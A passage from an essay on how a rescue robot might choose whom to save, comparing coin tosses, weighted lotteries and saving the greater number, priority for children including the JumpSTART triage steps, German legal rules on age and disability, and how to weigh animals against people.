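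Scanlon's complaint about tossing a coin, that an extra person makes no difference to what the rescuer should do, also applies to saving the greater number. In *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, Saunders considers a choice between saving three people and saving one. If a second person joins the smaller group, a rule of saving the greater number still sends the rescuer to the three, so the newcomer makes no difference. In a lottery weighted by group size, the newcomer raises the smaller group's chance of rescue from 1/4 to 2/5, and each extra person on either side improves that side's chance.

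With one person in one room and two in the other, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the two | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Save the greater number | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Over 300 such incidents, the coin would save about 450 people, the weighted lottery about 500 and the greater-number rule 600.

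The gap between the two lotteries widens as the larger group grows. For one person against n others, their average shortfalls compared with saving the larger group are:

coin toss: (n − 1)/2

weighted lottery: (n − 1)/(n + 1)

If a machine must choose between saving one person and saving fifty, flipping a coin loses 24.5 more lives on average than always saving the fifty. A lottery weighted by group size, which gives the lone person a 1 in 51 chance, loses just under one more. That average loss stays below one life however large the other group is, but it can be much higher when both groups are large. With 100 people against 200, the weighted lottery loses about 33 more lives on average than always saving the 200.

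Scanlon objects that a rescuer who has given everyone's claim its full weight has already found the stronger case, and has no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007) adds that a rescuer should distribute rescue itself rather than chances of it. Saunders replies that distributing chances is reasonable when the good itself is indivisible.

*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) presents a harder case for lotteries. A rescuer can save either one group of 500 people or one of 500 separate pairs. Any lottery that counts each person equally gives the large group a one-third chance, so two times out of three the rescuer saves a pair instead of the 500. Tank and colleagues don't reject weighted lotteries because of this case. They conclude that such lotteries can favour larger numbers to varying degrees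 and need not make the largest group the most likely winner. But a real disaster could involve a crowded shelter surrounded by hundreds of occupied houses, and a rule that would usually send the only robot to one of the houses is very hard to defend.

### Broome on fairness

John Broome agrees with Taurek that tossing a coin is fair, but still thinks the rescuer should save the larger group. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory behind this view. On this theory, people have a claim to a good when others owe it to them, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If a robot can save only one person or two others, and all three have equally strong claims to rescue, it must treat them equally to be perfectly fair, which it could do only by saving nobody.

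Critics object that Broome's theory of fairness favors letting everyone die when rescuers can't save everyone, since that treats people equally. As advice, this would be absurd, but Piller answers that Broome never meant fairness alone to settle what to do. Claims also require rescuers to satisfy them, and the more they satisfy, the better. A lottery is a compromise that gives people equal chances when equal outcomes would mean letting everyone die.

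Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, explains that fairness calls for a weighted lottery when people's claims to something indivisible differ in strength. If one person's claim is twice as strong as another's, their chances should be 2/3 and 1/3. These weights depend on the strength of each person's claim, not on how many people are in the same room. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, therefore regards a coin toss as the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five when all have equal claims. He would still save the five without tossing a coin, because he thinks the greater good overrides fairness.

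On this view, a fire service could admit that sending its robot to the larger group is unfair to the lone person, and send it there anyway. But it would have to decide how many extra lives justify how much unfairness. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that a coin toss might be the right way to choose between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001. The larger group has only one more person, as in the choice between one and two, so the number of extra lives cannot settle the matter alone. Perhaps it also matters that a million people would lose their chance of rescue without a toss, but a designer would still need a threshold, and Broome's theory doesn't supply one.

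### When survival is uncertain

If survival is uncertain, "the greater number" could mean the most people reached or the most expected survivors. These conflict in the earlier two-room example, where one person has a 0.9 chance of surviving if reached and two others have a 0.4 chance each. Parfit's reasoning points to the most expected survivors, because the harm to be added up across people is death. That favors the one person, since reaching them gives 0.9 expected survivors and reaching the other two gives 0.8.

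Taurek's equal chance could mean an equal chance of being reached or an equal chance of surviving. Tossing a coin between the rooms gives everyone the same chance of being reached, but the one person then has a 0.45 chance of surviving and the others have 0.2 each. To equalise survival, the robot would have to go to the one person only 4/13 of the time, which would give everyone a chance of about 0.28. This becomes perverse when the prospects differ more. If one person would have a 0.9 chance of surviving if reached and another only 0.01, the robot would go to the nearly hopeless case about 99% of the time, and each would have less than a 1% chance of living. An equal-chance rule is therefore plausible only for being reached, although the people in the rooms care about surviving.

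Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the tie-breaking argument, because exact ties become rare. Suppose Alan has a 0.9 chance of survival and Bob and Christine have 0.4 each. If a better chance makes a claim stronger, Alan's claim outweighs Bob's and there is no tie for Christine to break. If claims are compared one at a time, Alan would even take priority over ten people with a 0.4 chance each, although four of them would survive on average. Preventing that result requires adding the ten people's claims together, which Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, and Scanlon wanted to avoid. If chances of survival don't affect the strength of a claim, Christine breaks the tie, but she would also break it if she and Bob had only a 1% chance each.

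A lottery weighted by headcount also does badly. In the two-room example it produces 0.83 expected survivors, while an ordinary coin toss produces 0.85 and going straight to the one person produces 0.9. Its weights would have to reflect survival chances as well as numbers. Broome's theory can handle unequal claims, but Piller points out that it leaves open what people have a claim to. If they have a claim to attention, all three claims may be equal, whereas claims to survival might vary with the odds.

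### Agreeing to a rule in advance

Taurek himself describes a way to justify saving the greater number without saying that one death matters less than two. He imagines a volcanic island with many people stranded at the north end, a few at the south, and a Coast Guard captain midway between them. A private boat owner could go south to save friends, but the captain's ship belongs to everyone, so the captain owes them all a justification. If the islanders didn't know where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all agree to a policy of saving the most people, because it would give each of them the best chance of being rescued.

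A public fire service's robot is in the captain's position. If someone is equally likely to be any of the three people in the two rooms, their chance of rescue is the average number saved divided by three. That chance is 1/2 with the coin, 5/9 with the weighted lottery and 2/3 with the greater-number rule. Under the greater-number rule, the person who turns out to be alone has no chance of rescue, but that rule gave them the best odds available when the service chose it.

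This argument works better than the others when survival is uncertain. People who don't know which room they will be in, or how badly hurt they will be, maximise their own chances of survival by choosing the rule with the most expected survivors. They can choose it without accepting that their own death would be a smaller loss than someone else's.

The agreement fails when people can predict where they will be. If Taurek's southerners live at the south end permanently, they know that equal payments for the ship would buy them less protection. Taurek thinks they could reasonably insist on paying less or on some other compensation. Parfit likewise thinks that if five people want a rescue service that would always choose them over David, they should pay his share. Saunders describes a fisherman who always sails alone in waters where four others sail together. Saunders also considers the reply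 that one policy covers many kinds of emergency, so the fisherman may be in the larger group when a building burns.

That reply works for most people, who spend time both alone and in crowds. It is weaker for a housebound person living alone, who will nearly always be outnumbered. Someone with severe heart disease can also predict a low score under a rule based on survival chances. A fire service could compensate these people with sprinklers, better alarms or a robot stationed nearby. If it does nothing, the claim that everyone would have agreed to the rule is partly false.

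The justification relies on nobody knowing who will be in each room, so it holds only if the operator fixes the rule before finding out. The operator also has to apply the rule even when the lone person turns out to be the mayor.

### First come, first served and nearest first

"First come, first served" and "nearest first" both avoid comparing the value of lives, and a robot can follow either rule without estimating anyone's chance of survival. "First come, first served" could rank people by when they call for help or by when sensors detect them. "Nearest first" ranks them by distance or travel time.

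Rescuing the nearest person first can save the most people when time is short. Suppose three equally injured people are one, two and four minutes from the exit, and a robot at the exit can drag out one at a time before the ceiling falls in six minutes. It needs two minutes to fetch the nearest person and four to fetch the next, so it saves two. If it started with the furthest person, it would save no one, because that round trip takes eight minutes.

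A nearest-first rule doesn't account for how badly people are hurt or how many are together. A robot with time for one trip would save one person a minute away rather than two people two minutes away, even if it could have brought both out together.

The moral objection is that nobody deserves rescue more for being near the door. A defender might answer that position works like a lottery, since anyone could have been closest. Abraham disagrees in *A Moral Dilemma and Types of Lotteries (Column 538)*, arguing that a "natural lottery" of strength, heredity or position is an arbitrary way of determining the result, not a lottery. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) makes the narrower point that an artificial lottery can be preferable when people suspect that the natural one is biased.

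There is often good reason to suspect bias in rescue. Drones based in the city centre reach the people who live there first every time. Hotel guests may pay more for rooms on a particular floor, and a wheelchair user may have no choice of floor. Rescuing people in the order they call also favours those who are awake, have a working phone and speak the operator's language over someone unconscious from smoke.

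Travel time is still a legitimate reason to go to one person before another, because it affects who survives. But an expected-lives calculation already includes it, so giving extra priority to people who are nearer would count travel time twice and could lead to more deaths.

First come, first served is more useful once a rescue has begun, because it would keep a robot from wavering between two people, as Winfield's robot did. But a rule with no exceptions would stop the robot from turning back for ten people it could easily save, so people choosing the rule in advance would want the robot to switch when that would clearly save more people.

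Some choices will remain tied, such as between two people with the same prospects at the same distance, and the case for Taurek's coin toss is strong here. Parfit agrees that when a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, tossing a coin gives each a chance and loses nothing. A robot could draw at random in a fraction of a second. If it always took the first name on its list, the same people might lose every tie.

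## Should children come first?

Suppose one of the two people in Room 2 of the earlier example, who each have a 0.4 chance of surviving if reached, is a child. A designer who wants children to count for more can multiply the child's chance by a priority weight, w, so that Room 2 scores:

0.4w + 0.4

Any weight above 1.25 for children raises Room 2's total above Room 1's 0.9. At 1.5, Room 2's total is 1.0, so the robot goes there instead of to Room 1.

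Over 100 such fires, the unweighted rule would save about 90 people, all of them adults. With a weight of 1.5, the robot would save about 40 children and 40 adults. A fire service that chose this weight would accept ten more deaths overall, because the robot would save 40 more children but 50 fewer adults.

A milder rule would use age only to break ties, which would not reduce the average number of lives saved. A stricter rule would always put children first, so a robot would try to save one child with a 1% chance of survival before ten adults with a 90% chance each, even though going to the adults first would save nine of them on average. How much priority children should get, and which children should get it, depends on why they should come first. There are at least four reasons, and they often favour different people.

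### Years to gain and years already lived

Children usually have longer left to live than adults, so a rule could add up life-years instead of lives. Suppose both adults in the example are 40 and would live another 40 years, while the child would live another 75. Room 1 then scores 0.9 × 40 = 36 expected life-years, and Room 2 scores 0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 40 = 46. This is equivalent to giving the child a weight of 75/40, or nearly 1.9. But if the person in Room 1 is 20 and would live another 60 years, Room 1 scores 54 and the robot goes there.

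In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel compare saving one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years with saving three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Counting life-years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30, while counting lives favours the three 70-year-olds. They find it unclear which choice is better. They agree that life-years matter, but object to adding them up without considering who gets them, because an extra year seems to matter more for someone who would otherwise die very young than for someone who has already lived eighty years.

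That objection leads to a different reason for favouring children, the "fair innings" argument. On this view, everyone has a claim to something like a normal lifespan, and the people who would die furthest short of it have the strongest claim. Persad and colleagues credit Alan Williams with a proposal to rank people by how far short of that lifespan they would fall without help.

Life-years and fair innings usually favour the same person, because most children are healthy. They conflict when a six-year-old has an illness that will kill her within ten years. A robot counting life-years would rescue a healthy 50-year-old before her, while one following fair innings would rescue her first because she has lived only six years.

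### Dependence on adults

One reason to rescue young children first is that they depend on others to escape. A three-year-old may be unable to open a fire door or find the stairs. Ghanbari, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage*, interviewed 30 Iranian experts, 21 of them clinicians with experience of disaster triage. Some wanted vulnerable casualties to have priority over others whose situations were otherwise the same, and they counted children as vulnerable, along with pregnant and breastfeeding women, disabled people and the elderly. Dependence is therefore also a reason to rescue an 85-year-old who cannot manage the stairs, whom fair innings would rank near the bottom, but it gives little reason to prioritize a fit 14-year-old.

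An expected-lives rule already accounts for much of children's helplessness if it subtracts each person's chance of surviving without the robot. Suppose an adult and a child each have a 0.8 chance of surviving if the robot reaches them, but alone the adult has a 0.3 chance and the child 0.05. The robot adds 0.5 by helping the adult and 0.75 by helping the child, so it goes to the child without any priority weight. Adding a weight for helplessness would count the child's lower chance of escaping alone twice.

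More than half of the experts in Ghanbari's study thought age was a reasonable way to choose between casualties with similar medical needs. One doctor argued that children are just beginning their lives and have a better chance of survival. If children are more likely to survive a particular injury, the survival estimate should reflect that, and the system does not need a separate weight for age to account for it.

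Dependence can also be a reason to favour adults, if others rely on them. An anaesthetist in the same study would choose a man raising five or six children over a single man. Persad and colleagues are wary of such reasoning, and note that critics attacked the Seattle committees that rationed kidney dialysis in the 1960s for favouring parents and churchgoers. A robot would also seldom have information about who had children.

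### Different bodies: JumpSTART

Children's bodies work differently, so a reading that is alarming in an adult may be normal in a child. Lou Romig, a doctor at the children's hospital in Miami, developed JumpSTART in 1995 to adapt START for them. In Sacramento County's *Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START)*, a protocol for ambulance crews, it applies from age one to eight. The steps, which the medical reference site FPnotebook also sets out, are:

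1. Can the child walk? If so, green.
2. Is the child breathing? If not, open the airway. A child who then starts breathing is red.
3. If the child still isn't breathing, is there a pulse? If not, black. If so, give five rescue breaths. A child who then starts breathing is red, and one who doesn't is black.
4. Is the breathing rate below 15 or above 45 a minute? If so, red.
5. Is there a pulse? If not, red.
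6. Is the child alert, or does the child respond to a voice or react normally to pain? If so, yellow. If not, red.

The rescue breaths are the main addition. Open Exam Prep's *Multiple Patients and Triage*, a study guide, explains that children's hearts usually stop because their breathing has failed. A few breaths may therefore be enough to restart the breathing of a child who still has a pulse. Under START, an adult who isn't breathing but has a pulse gets a black tag.

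The other changes can make a child either more or less urgent. None of the casualties in this table can walk, and the last three have a pulse:

| Casualty | START | JumpSTART |
|---|---|---|
| Not breathing after the airway is open, but starts after five rescue breaths | Black | Red |
| Breathing 12 times a minute, alert and following commands | Yellow | Red |
| Breathing 40 times a minute, alert and following commands | Red | Yellow |
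| Breathing 25 times a minute, responds to a voice but can't follow commands | Red | Yellow |

JumpSTART uses age to interpret a child's readings but gives children no extra priority, so a child tagged red ranks level with an adult tagged red. Someone who thinks every life counts equally could readily accept it. *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*, an archived US government page, calls it probably the most common method for triaging children in mass casualty incidents in the United States, but notes that formal research on its efficacy is limited.

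A robot that can't touch casualties can't complete step 3. It would have to call a medic to a child who has stopped breathing and may have little time left. CHEMM's *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*, a US health department guide, recommends pain relief for children tagged black who are still alive.

### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues take fair innings seriously but reject a rule of always helping the youngest first, since most of the help would go to infants. They consider the death of a 20-year-old worse than that of a two-month-old, although the baby has had less life. The 20-year-old has a developed personality and unfinished plans, and other people have put years of care and teaching into her. Persad and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought most people find an infant's death terrible, a three-year-old's worse and an adolescent's worse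 still.

Their alternative, the complete lives system, combines five principles:

- priority for younger people who have not yet had a complete life
- prognosis, because someone who will die soon anyway cannot reach a complete life
- saving the most lives
- lotteries between people with roughly equal claims
- priority for people who can help to save others, but only in a public health emergency.

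They draw the result as a curve. A person's chance of getting treatment starts low at birth, rises through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then falls. A robot that followed the curve would rescue a 25-year-old before a four-year-old with the same prospects. If the adults in the two-room example are both 30, a toddler in Room 2 would get a weight below 1, which would strengthen the case for Room 1.

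One objection to the curve is that it is unfair to small children. If having had little life gives someone a strong claim, a four-year-old's claim should be stronger than a 25-year-old's. Persad and colleagues answer that a teenager has received care and education that will be wasted without a complete life. This seems to count against teenagers whom society has neglected, so Persad and colleagues base priority on the investment a person was entitled to by that age, whether or not they received it. That protects poor teenagers, but it doesn't explain why investment should outweigh the four-year-old's greater loss.

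Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) returned to the dispute a year later in *Standing By Our Principles*, replying to Kerstein and Bognar, who favour treating the sickest first and taking quality of life into account. Both sides put adolescents before infants, though on different grounds, so neither supports "children first" in the ordinary sense.

The system would be hard to program. Its curve runs from "minimum" to "maximum" with no numbers in between, and the 2009 paper describes the system as a framework, not an algorithm. The paper proposes balancing the principles instead of putting them in a strict order, but doesn't specify how many 60-year-olds should outweigh one 20-year-old. A designer would have to decide whether a teenager's weight should be above 1.25.

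Persad and colleagues also designed the system for resources that stay scarce, such as donor hearts. They reject treating the sickest first because, when there will never be enough hearts, helping someone later always means denying a heart to someone else. At a fire, where more crews may be ten minutes away, it can be better to rescue the person in the most urgent danger first, as it was when the robot had time for both rooms.

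### Equal worth and age discrimination

Giving children's lives any extra weight is open to the objection that all lives have equal worth. A 70-year-old who dies loses all the life she has left, just as a child does, and her wish to go on living may be as strong. John Harris, whom Persad and colleagues quote, held that everyone's desire to stay alive deserves the same respect.

They reply that equal respect doesn't require equal chances. It would be odd to toss a coin between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months. The example is persuasive mainly because the gap is so large. It gives much less support for ranking a ten-year-old above a 45-year-old, when both could expect to live for decades.

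Defenders of putting children first have a stronger reply to the charge of age discrimination. People usually stay the same sex and race for life, but everyone who is 65 was once 25. A rule that favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, since each person gets higher priority when young and lower priority when old.

This can be combined with the earlier argument about agreeing to a rule in advance. Suppose a person will be in one fire, at age 10 or 60 with equal probability. In either case, the robot can save only that person or someone of the other age, and anyone it reaches is certain to survive. A rescued 10-year-old gains 70 years of life and a rescued 60-year-old gains 20.

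| Rule | Chance of rescue | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20) = 22.5 |
| Child first | 1/2 | 0.5 × 70 = 35 |

Someone who didn't know how old they would be at the time of the fire would have good reason to choose the child-first rule, because it gives them the same chance of rescue and more years of life if rescued. This is a good argument for using age to break ties. It is a weaker argument for favoring children when that reduces the number of survivors, because the person would then be accepting a lower chance of rescue in return for those extra years.

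The reply also holds only if the rule lasts a lifetime. If a city adopts it next year, residents who are already 65 will get lower priority without having had higher priority at ten. And if the rule counts life-years, people with a lifelong condition that shortens life will score lower than others their age throughout their lives. They will never have top priority, so the comparison with ageing doesn't hold for them.

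### Guessing age through smoke

Persad and colleagues consider age a practical criterion because officials can check identity documents. In a burning flat, a robot may have only a blurred outline from a thermal camera, a voice, or a neighbour's word that a girl sleeps in the back bedroom. Size distinguishes a toddler from most adults if the camera can see the whole body, but it can't reliably distinguish a 13-year-old from a short adult, or a 38-year-old from a 45-year-old, as the complete lives curve would require. Breathing rate is misleading too, because young children and many badly injured adults both breathe faster than healthy adults.

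A careful program would therefore work with the probability that someone is a child. Suppose its software correctly labels 80% of children as children, but also labels 10% of adults as children. In a building where one resident in five is a child, the probability that a person with that label really is one is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

If a known child has a weight of 1.5, this person should get 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.33. That is above 1.25, so the robot goes to Room 2. In a building where only one resident in ten is a child, the same label gives a probability of 0.47 and a weight of 1.24, so the robot goes to Room 1. With the same image and software, who is rescued depends on the neighbours' ages.

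At a weight of 1.5, the robot should choose Room 2 only if the person is more likely than not to be a child, because either mistake about the person's age lowers the designer's weighted total by 0.1. If the robot goes to Room 2 and finds a small adult, the expected number of survivors is 0.8 instead of 0.9, and no child has been helped. If it overlooks a real child and goes to Room 1, the weighted total is 0.9 instead of 1.0.

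Giving children a larger weight makes the robot act on weaker evidence that someone is a child. With a weight of 3, the loss from overlooking a child is 0.7, while the loss from going to Room 2 for a small adult is still 0.1. The robot should then choose Room 2 even if the chance that the person is a child is 1 in 8. At those odds, most of its detours would be for adults, and every detour would lower the expected number of survivors.

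Errors about age matter even when children get no priority, because the robot has to choose between START and JumpSTART by age. An adult breathing 40 times a minute drops from red to yellow if the software takes him for an eight-year-old. A child mistaken for a small adult could get a black tag when five breaths would have restarted her breathing. Sacramento County tells crews who don't know a casualty's age to use JumpSTART if the person looks like a child and START if they look like a young adult. A robot with a poor view could run both checklists and ask a medic to look if the colours differ.

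### German rules on personal features

German authorities have written several rules for cars and hospitals on whether age and other personal features may affect whose life comes first. Most of these rules apply to rescue robots only by analogy.

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Rule 9 of the 20 in its report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It doubted that anyone could program a choice between two lives in a way beyond ethical question, and noted that cars could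 not yet reliably predict the effects of a crash. Its rules were only recommendations, even for carmakers.

If a rescue robot followed rule 9 word for word, the ban on distinctions by age would rule out JumpSTART, and the ban on distinctions by physical constitution might prevent the robot from considering a weak heart when estimating survival. A better rule for triage would let the robot use age to judge who needs help and who is likely to survive, but not to value one survivor more than another.

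A binding clause followed in 2021, in section 1e(2) no. 2 of the road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). It requires a self-driving vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weight their lives by personal characteristics. The clause doesn't mention numbers, so its wording leaves open whether a car may endanger one person to spare two.

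This clause covers only motor vehicles driving autonomously in approved areas of public road space. The act defines motor vehicles as powered land vehicles that don't run on rails. The clause therefore doesn't apply to a drone, or to a tracked robot inside a burning building. It might apply to a driverless fire engine on the way to a fire, unless emergency vehicles were exempt. Even then, it would govern only whom the engine endangered by its driving, not whom it rescued on arrival.

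The hospital rules began with people with disabilities who feared that doctors would put them last if intensive care beds ran out during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to protect them. The court said doctors may consider a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness, but not long-term survival. Ranking by long-term survival would aim at "maximising human lifespans as such" and regularly disadvantage people whose disabilities shorten their lives, or whom doctors wrongly assume to have less time left. This is a strong argument against counting life-years, although the case concerned disability and the court did not rule on priority for children.

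Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and barred them from considering age, disability or frailty. It applied only to intensive care, and only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so it would not have covered casualties waiting outside a collapsed building.

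Fourteen doctors challenged section 5c with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, Germany's disability council. On 23 September 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court struck the section down because it found that the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule. Two of the eight judges dissented. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the official gazette, records that the section is void and incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation.

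In its 2025 decision, the court never examined whether excluding age was right, so the decision should not be read as permission to rank by age. According to the Library of Congress, the federal states may pass similar rules if they respect the 2021 decision. A statement from Saxony's media service, Medienservice Sachsen, called on state legislatures to do so quickly and to make their rules uniform and free of discrimination.

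Germany's constitution applies directly to a public fire service. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the ban on disability discrimination binds all state authority and covers indirect discrimination. A city could therefore violate the ban by using a robot that penalizes slow evacuations, if the penalty always put wheelchair users last. The article containing the ban does not list age. But the court also held that human dignity prohibits weighing one life against another, and giving a child a priority weight of 1.5 looks very much like that. Using age only to break an exact tie is easier to defend, but the court has not ruled on either use of age.

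## Could saving several animals ever outweigh saving one person?

A priority weight can also count a life for less, and most people would give a dog a weight far below a person's. How far below matters when the person is unlikely to survive. Suppose a robot can reach only one of two rooms before the roof falls. One holds a man with a 0.05 chance of surviving if reached, and the other holds ten dogs with a 0.9 chance each. If a person counts as 1 and a dog as w, the scores are:

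man: 0.05

dogs: 10 × 0.9 × w = 9w

The dogs win once w exceeds 0.05/9, or 1/180.

| Weight of one dog | Score for the ten dogs | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.9 | Dogs |
| 1/100 | 0.09 | Dogs |
| 1/180 | 0.05 | Tie |
| 1/1,000 | 0.009 | Man |

A 5% chance of saving the person adds up over many fires, though it is easy to dismiss in one. Over 100 such fires, a robot would save about five people if it always went to the person, or about 900 dogs if it always went to the dogs. A fire service that chose the dogs would lose one person it could have saved for every 180 dogs it rescued.

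### Strict priority for people

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) opens with someone who enters a burning building and comes out with a cat when they could just as easily have saved a person. The researchers think most people would find that choice unintelligible. Under a strict priority rule based on this reaction, the robot compares rooms by expected human survivors and counts animals only to break a tie.

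Some defend putting people first by pointing to self-consciousness, moral agency and deep relationships, which animals lack or have only in a simple form. Others think everyone has special duties to their own species. A fire service could add that it owes rescue to the residents who pay for it. These are good reasons to give a person much more weight than a dog, but a further argument is needed to show that no number of dogs could ever outweigh a person.

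Strict priority also goes wrong when the chance of saving a person is tiny. Suppose an animal shelter is on fire, and the robot could free 200 dogs by opening one door. If its software estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is in the office upstairs, the robot searches the office while the dogs burn. Even when there are people in both rooms, the robot would choose a room where it had a 50% chance of saving one person over a room where it had a 49.9% chance of saving one person and could also save forty dogs. Since exact ties are rare, animals would almost never affect its route.

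*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) compares ordinary people's reasoning with a hybrid view described by Robert Nozick. On this view, animals' interests can be added up and traded against each other, but people have rights that block such trades. This would give a robot that puts people strictly first a sensible way to choose between two kennels, but the robot would still search an empty office for people before rescuing any animals.

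### Regan's lifeboat

The philosopher Tom Regan defended animal rights but still put people first in an emergency. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that every "subject-of-a-life", which includes at least all normal mammals over a year old, has equal inherent value, and that nobody may treat one as a mere resource. He then imagined four adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four. All five will die unless one goes overboard, and Regan thought it should be the dog. In a 1985 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he added that it wouldn't be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four people.

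Abbate explains in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* that, for Regan, death is a harm because it ends all opportunities for satisfaction, and a person has more kinds of satisfaction to lose than a dog does. Regan's "worse-off principle" compares these losses one individual at a time. Each dog loses less than each person, so adding more dogs doesn't change the result. Regan accepted that if death were a greater harm to a dog than to any human aboard, a million humans could be thrown overboard to save the dog.

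The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, replied that refusing to count lives had extraordinary results. Regan wanted to abolish harmful animal experiments. But if a fatal virus infected both dogs and humans, and only lethal experiments could produce a cure, Regan's reasoning would favour experimenting on a million sick dogs over one sick human.

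Regan had answered a related charge by limiting the lifeboat verdict to cases where everyone already faces the same danger and nobody's rights were violated in putting them there. Most house fires would meet those conditions, but a fire in an animal laboratory wouldn't, because on Regan's view keeping dogs there violates their rights. Singer, borrowing a point from Dale Jamieson, objected that rescuers don't ask whether someone in the water fell or was pushed. It would be just as odd for a robot to check why a dog was in the building.

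Regan's example also assumes that whoever stays in the boat will live. If a low chance of survival weakens a claim to rescue, the man's claim is 0.05 times what he would lose by dying, and each dog's is 0.9 times what it would lose. If the man's loss is less than 18 times a dog's, the dog's claim is stronger, and the robot would save even one dog instead of him, since numbers don't matter on Regan's view. If chances don't affect claims, the robot goes to the man however small his chance of survival, as under strict priority.

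Using this principle in a building full of people is also a problem, because it ranks people against each other as well. Regan thought that the death of a woman in her prime was a greater harm than that of her senile mother. In 2004 he added that the highest satisfaction comes from thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate argues that this view favours privileged people over those who have had fewer opportunities for such satisfactions, and that Regan should stop comparing the value of lives. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, argues instead that Regan is right to sacrifice the dog and should give up the claim that all subjects-of-a-life have equal worth.

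### Adding up animals' interests

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1989) argues for giving animals' interests equal consideration, which doesn't require identical treatment. The same amount of pain counts equally whoever feels it. But interests described in the same words can differ, and lecture notes titled *Peter Singer* give the examples of spanking a baby and spanking a horse, and of the life of a mouse and the life of a normal adult human. Singer can therefore agree that a man loses more by dying than a dog does. Unlike Regan, he adds up the dogs' losses, and with enough dogs the total exceeds the man's loss.

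On this approach, a dog's weight depends on how much it loses by dying compared with a person. Suppose a robot can save either ten dogs with ten years left each or one man with forty. Counting years alone gives each dog a weight of 1/4, so the ten dogs total 2.5 against the man's 1, and the robot goes to the dogs. If a year of human life also contains ten times as much value, each dog's weight falls to 1/40, the ten total only 1/4, and the robot goes to the man.

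Shelly Kagan would reduce the dog's weight further. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he argues that the mental capacities that make a being matter morally come in degrees, so beings with more of them should normally count for more. A dog's loss would then count for less than an equal loss to a person. If it counted for a tenth as much, the dog's weight would fall from 1/40 to 1/400 and the robot would go to the man. Kagan doesn't give a number, and he admits that philosophers are a long way from an adequate theory of how to count animals. He also calls our present treatment of animals a moral horror, so he doesn't consider a lower weight negligible.

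If weights depend on mental capacities, people with severe cognitive impairments would count for less than other people. Kagan accepts this ugly consequence, but softens it by giving them some credit because they could have been persons with full capacities. Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, which seems to imply small differences in status among them. We could give everyone in the normal human range the same status, but Kagan finds it hard to say why differences should stop mattering exactly there. Singer has a similar problem, because someone with fewer capacities may have less to lose by dying.

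A designer can avoid ranking people this way by giving every human a weight of 1. That is also the only practical option, since a camera may be able to tell a dog from a person but can't measure anyone's capacity for moral thought. But then the dog's lower weight can't rest on individual capacities alone.

Under any additive rule that gives animals some weight, enough animals will outweigh a person. If a hen's weight is 1/10,000, a barn of 20,000 hens scores 2, while a farmer who is certain to survive if reached scores 1. A robot that had to choose between opening the barn doors to free the hens and rescuing the farmer would leave him to die. Many people who would send the robot to the ten dogs would reject this result, and lowering the hen's weight only raises the number of hens needed to outweigh him.

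### A threshold or a cap

One compromise is to put people first unless their chance of rescue is below some minimum, such as 1%. The robot would then try to save the man with a 5% chance before the ten dogs, but it would open the kennel door despite a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone was in the shelter's office.

The threshold should apply to the total number of people the robot can expect to save, rather than to each person's chance separately. Otherwise, the robot could ignore 200 people trapped in a hotel who each have a 0.9% chance of being saved, although reaching them would save almost two people on average. Small chances also add up over time. If robots ignored a 0.9% chance of saving someone in each of 1,000 fires, about nine people would die who could have been saved, which would be a terrible trade for saving one cat per fire.

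Ignoring small differences between rooms can also make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose it disregards any difference below one percentage point and then picks the room with more dogs:

| Room | Person's chance if reached | Dogs, all certain to survive if reached |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 0.494 | 5 |
| C | 0.488 | 10 |

It ranks B above A and C above B, because each of those differences is only 0.006. But it ranks A above C, because that difference is 0.012.

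A cap on the total weight of animals works better. If N is the expected number of dogs saved, their score could be:

0.02 × N / (N + 10)

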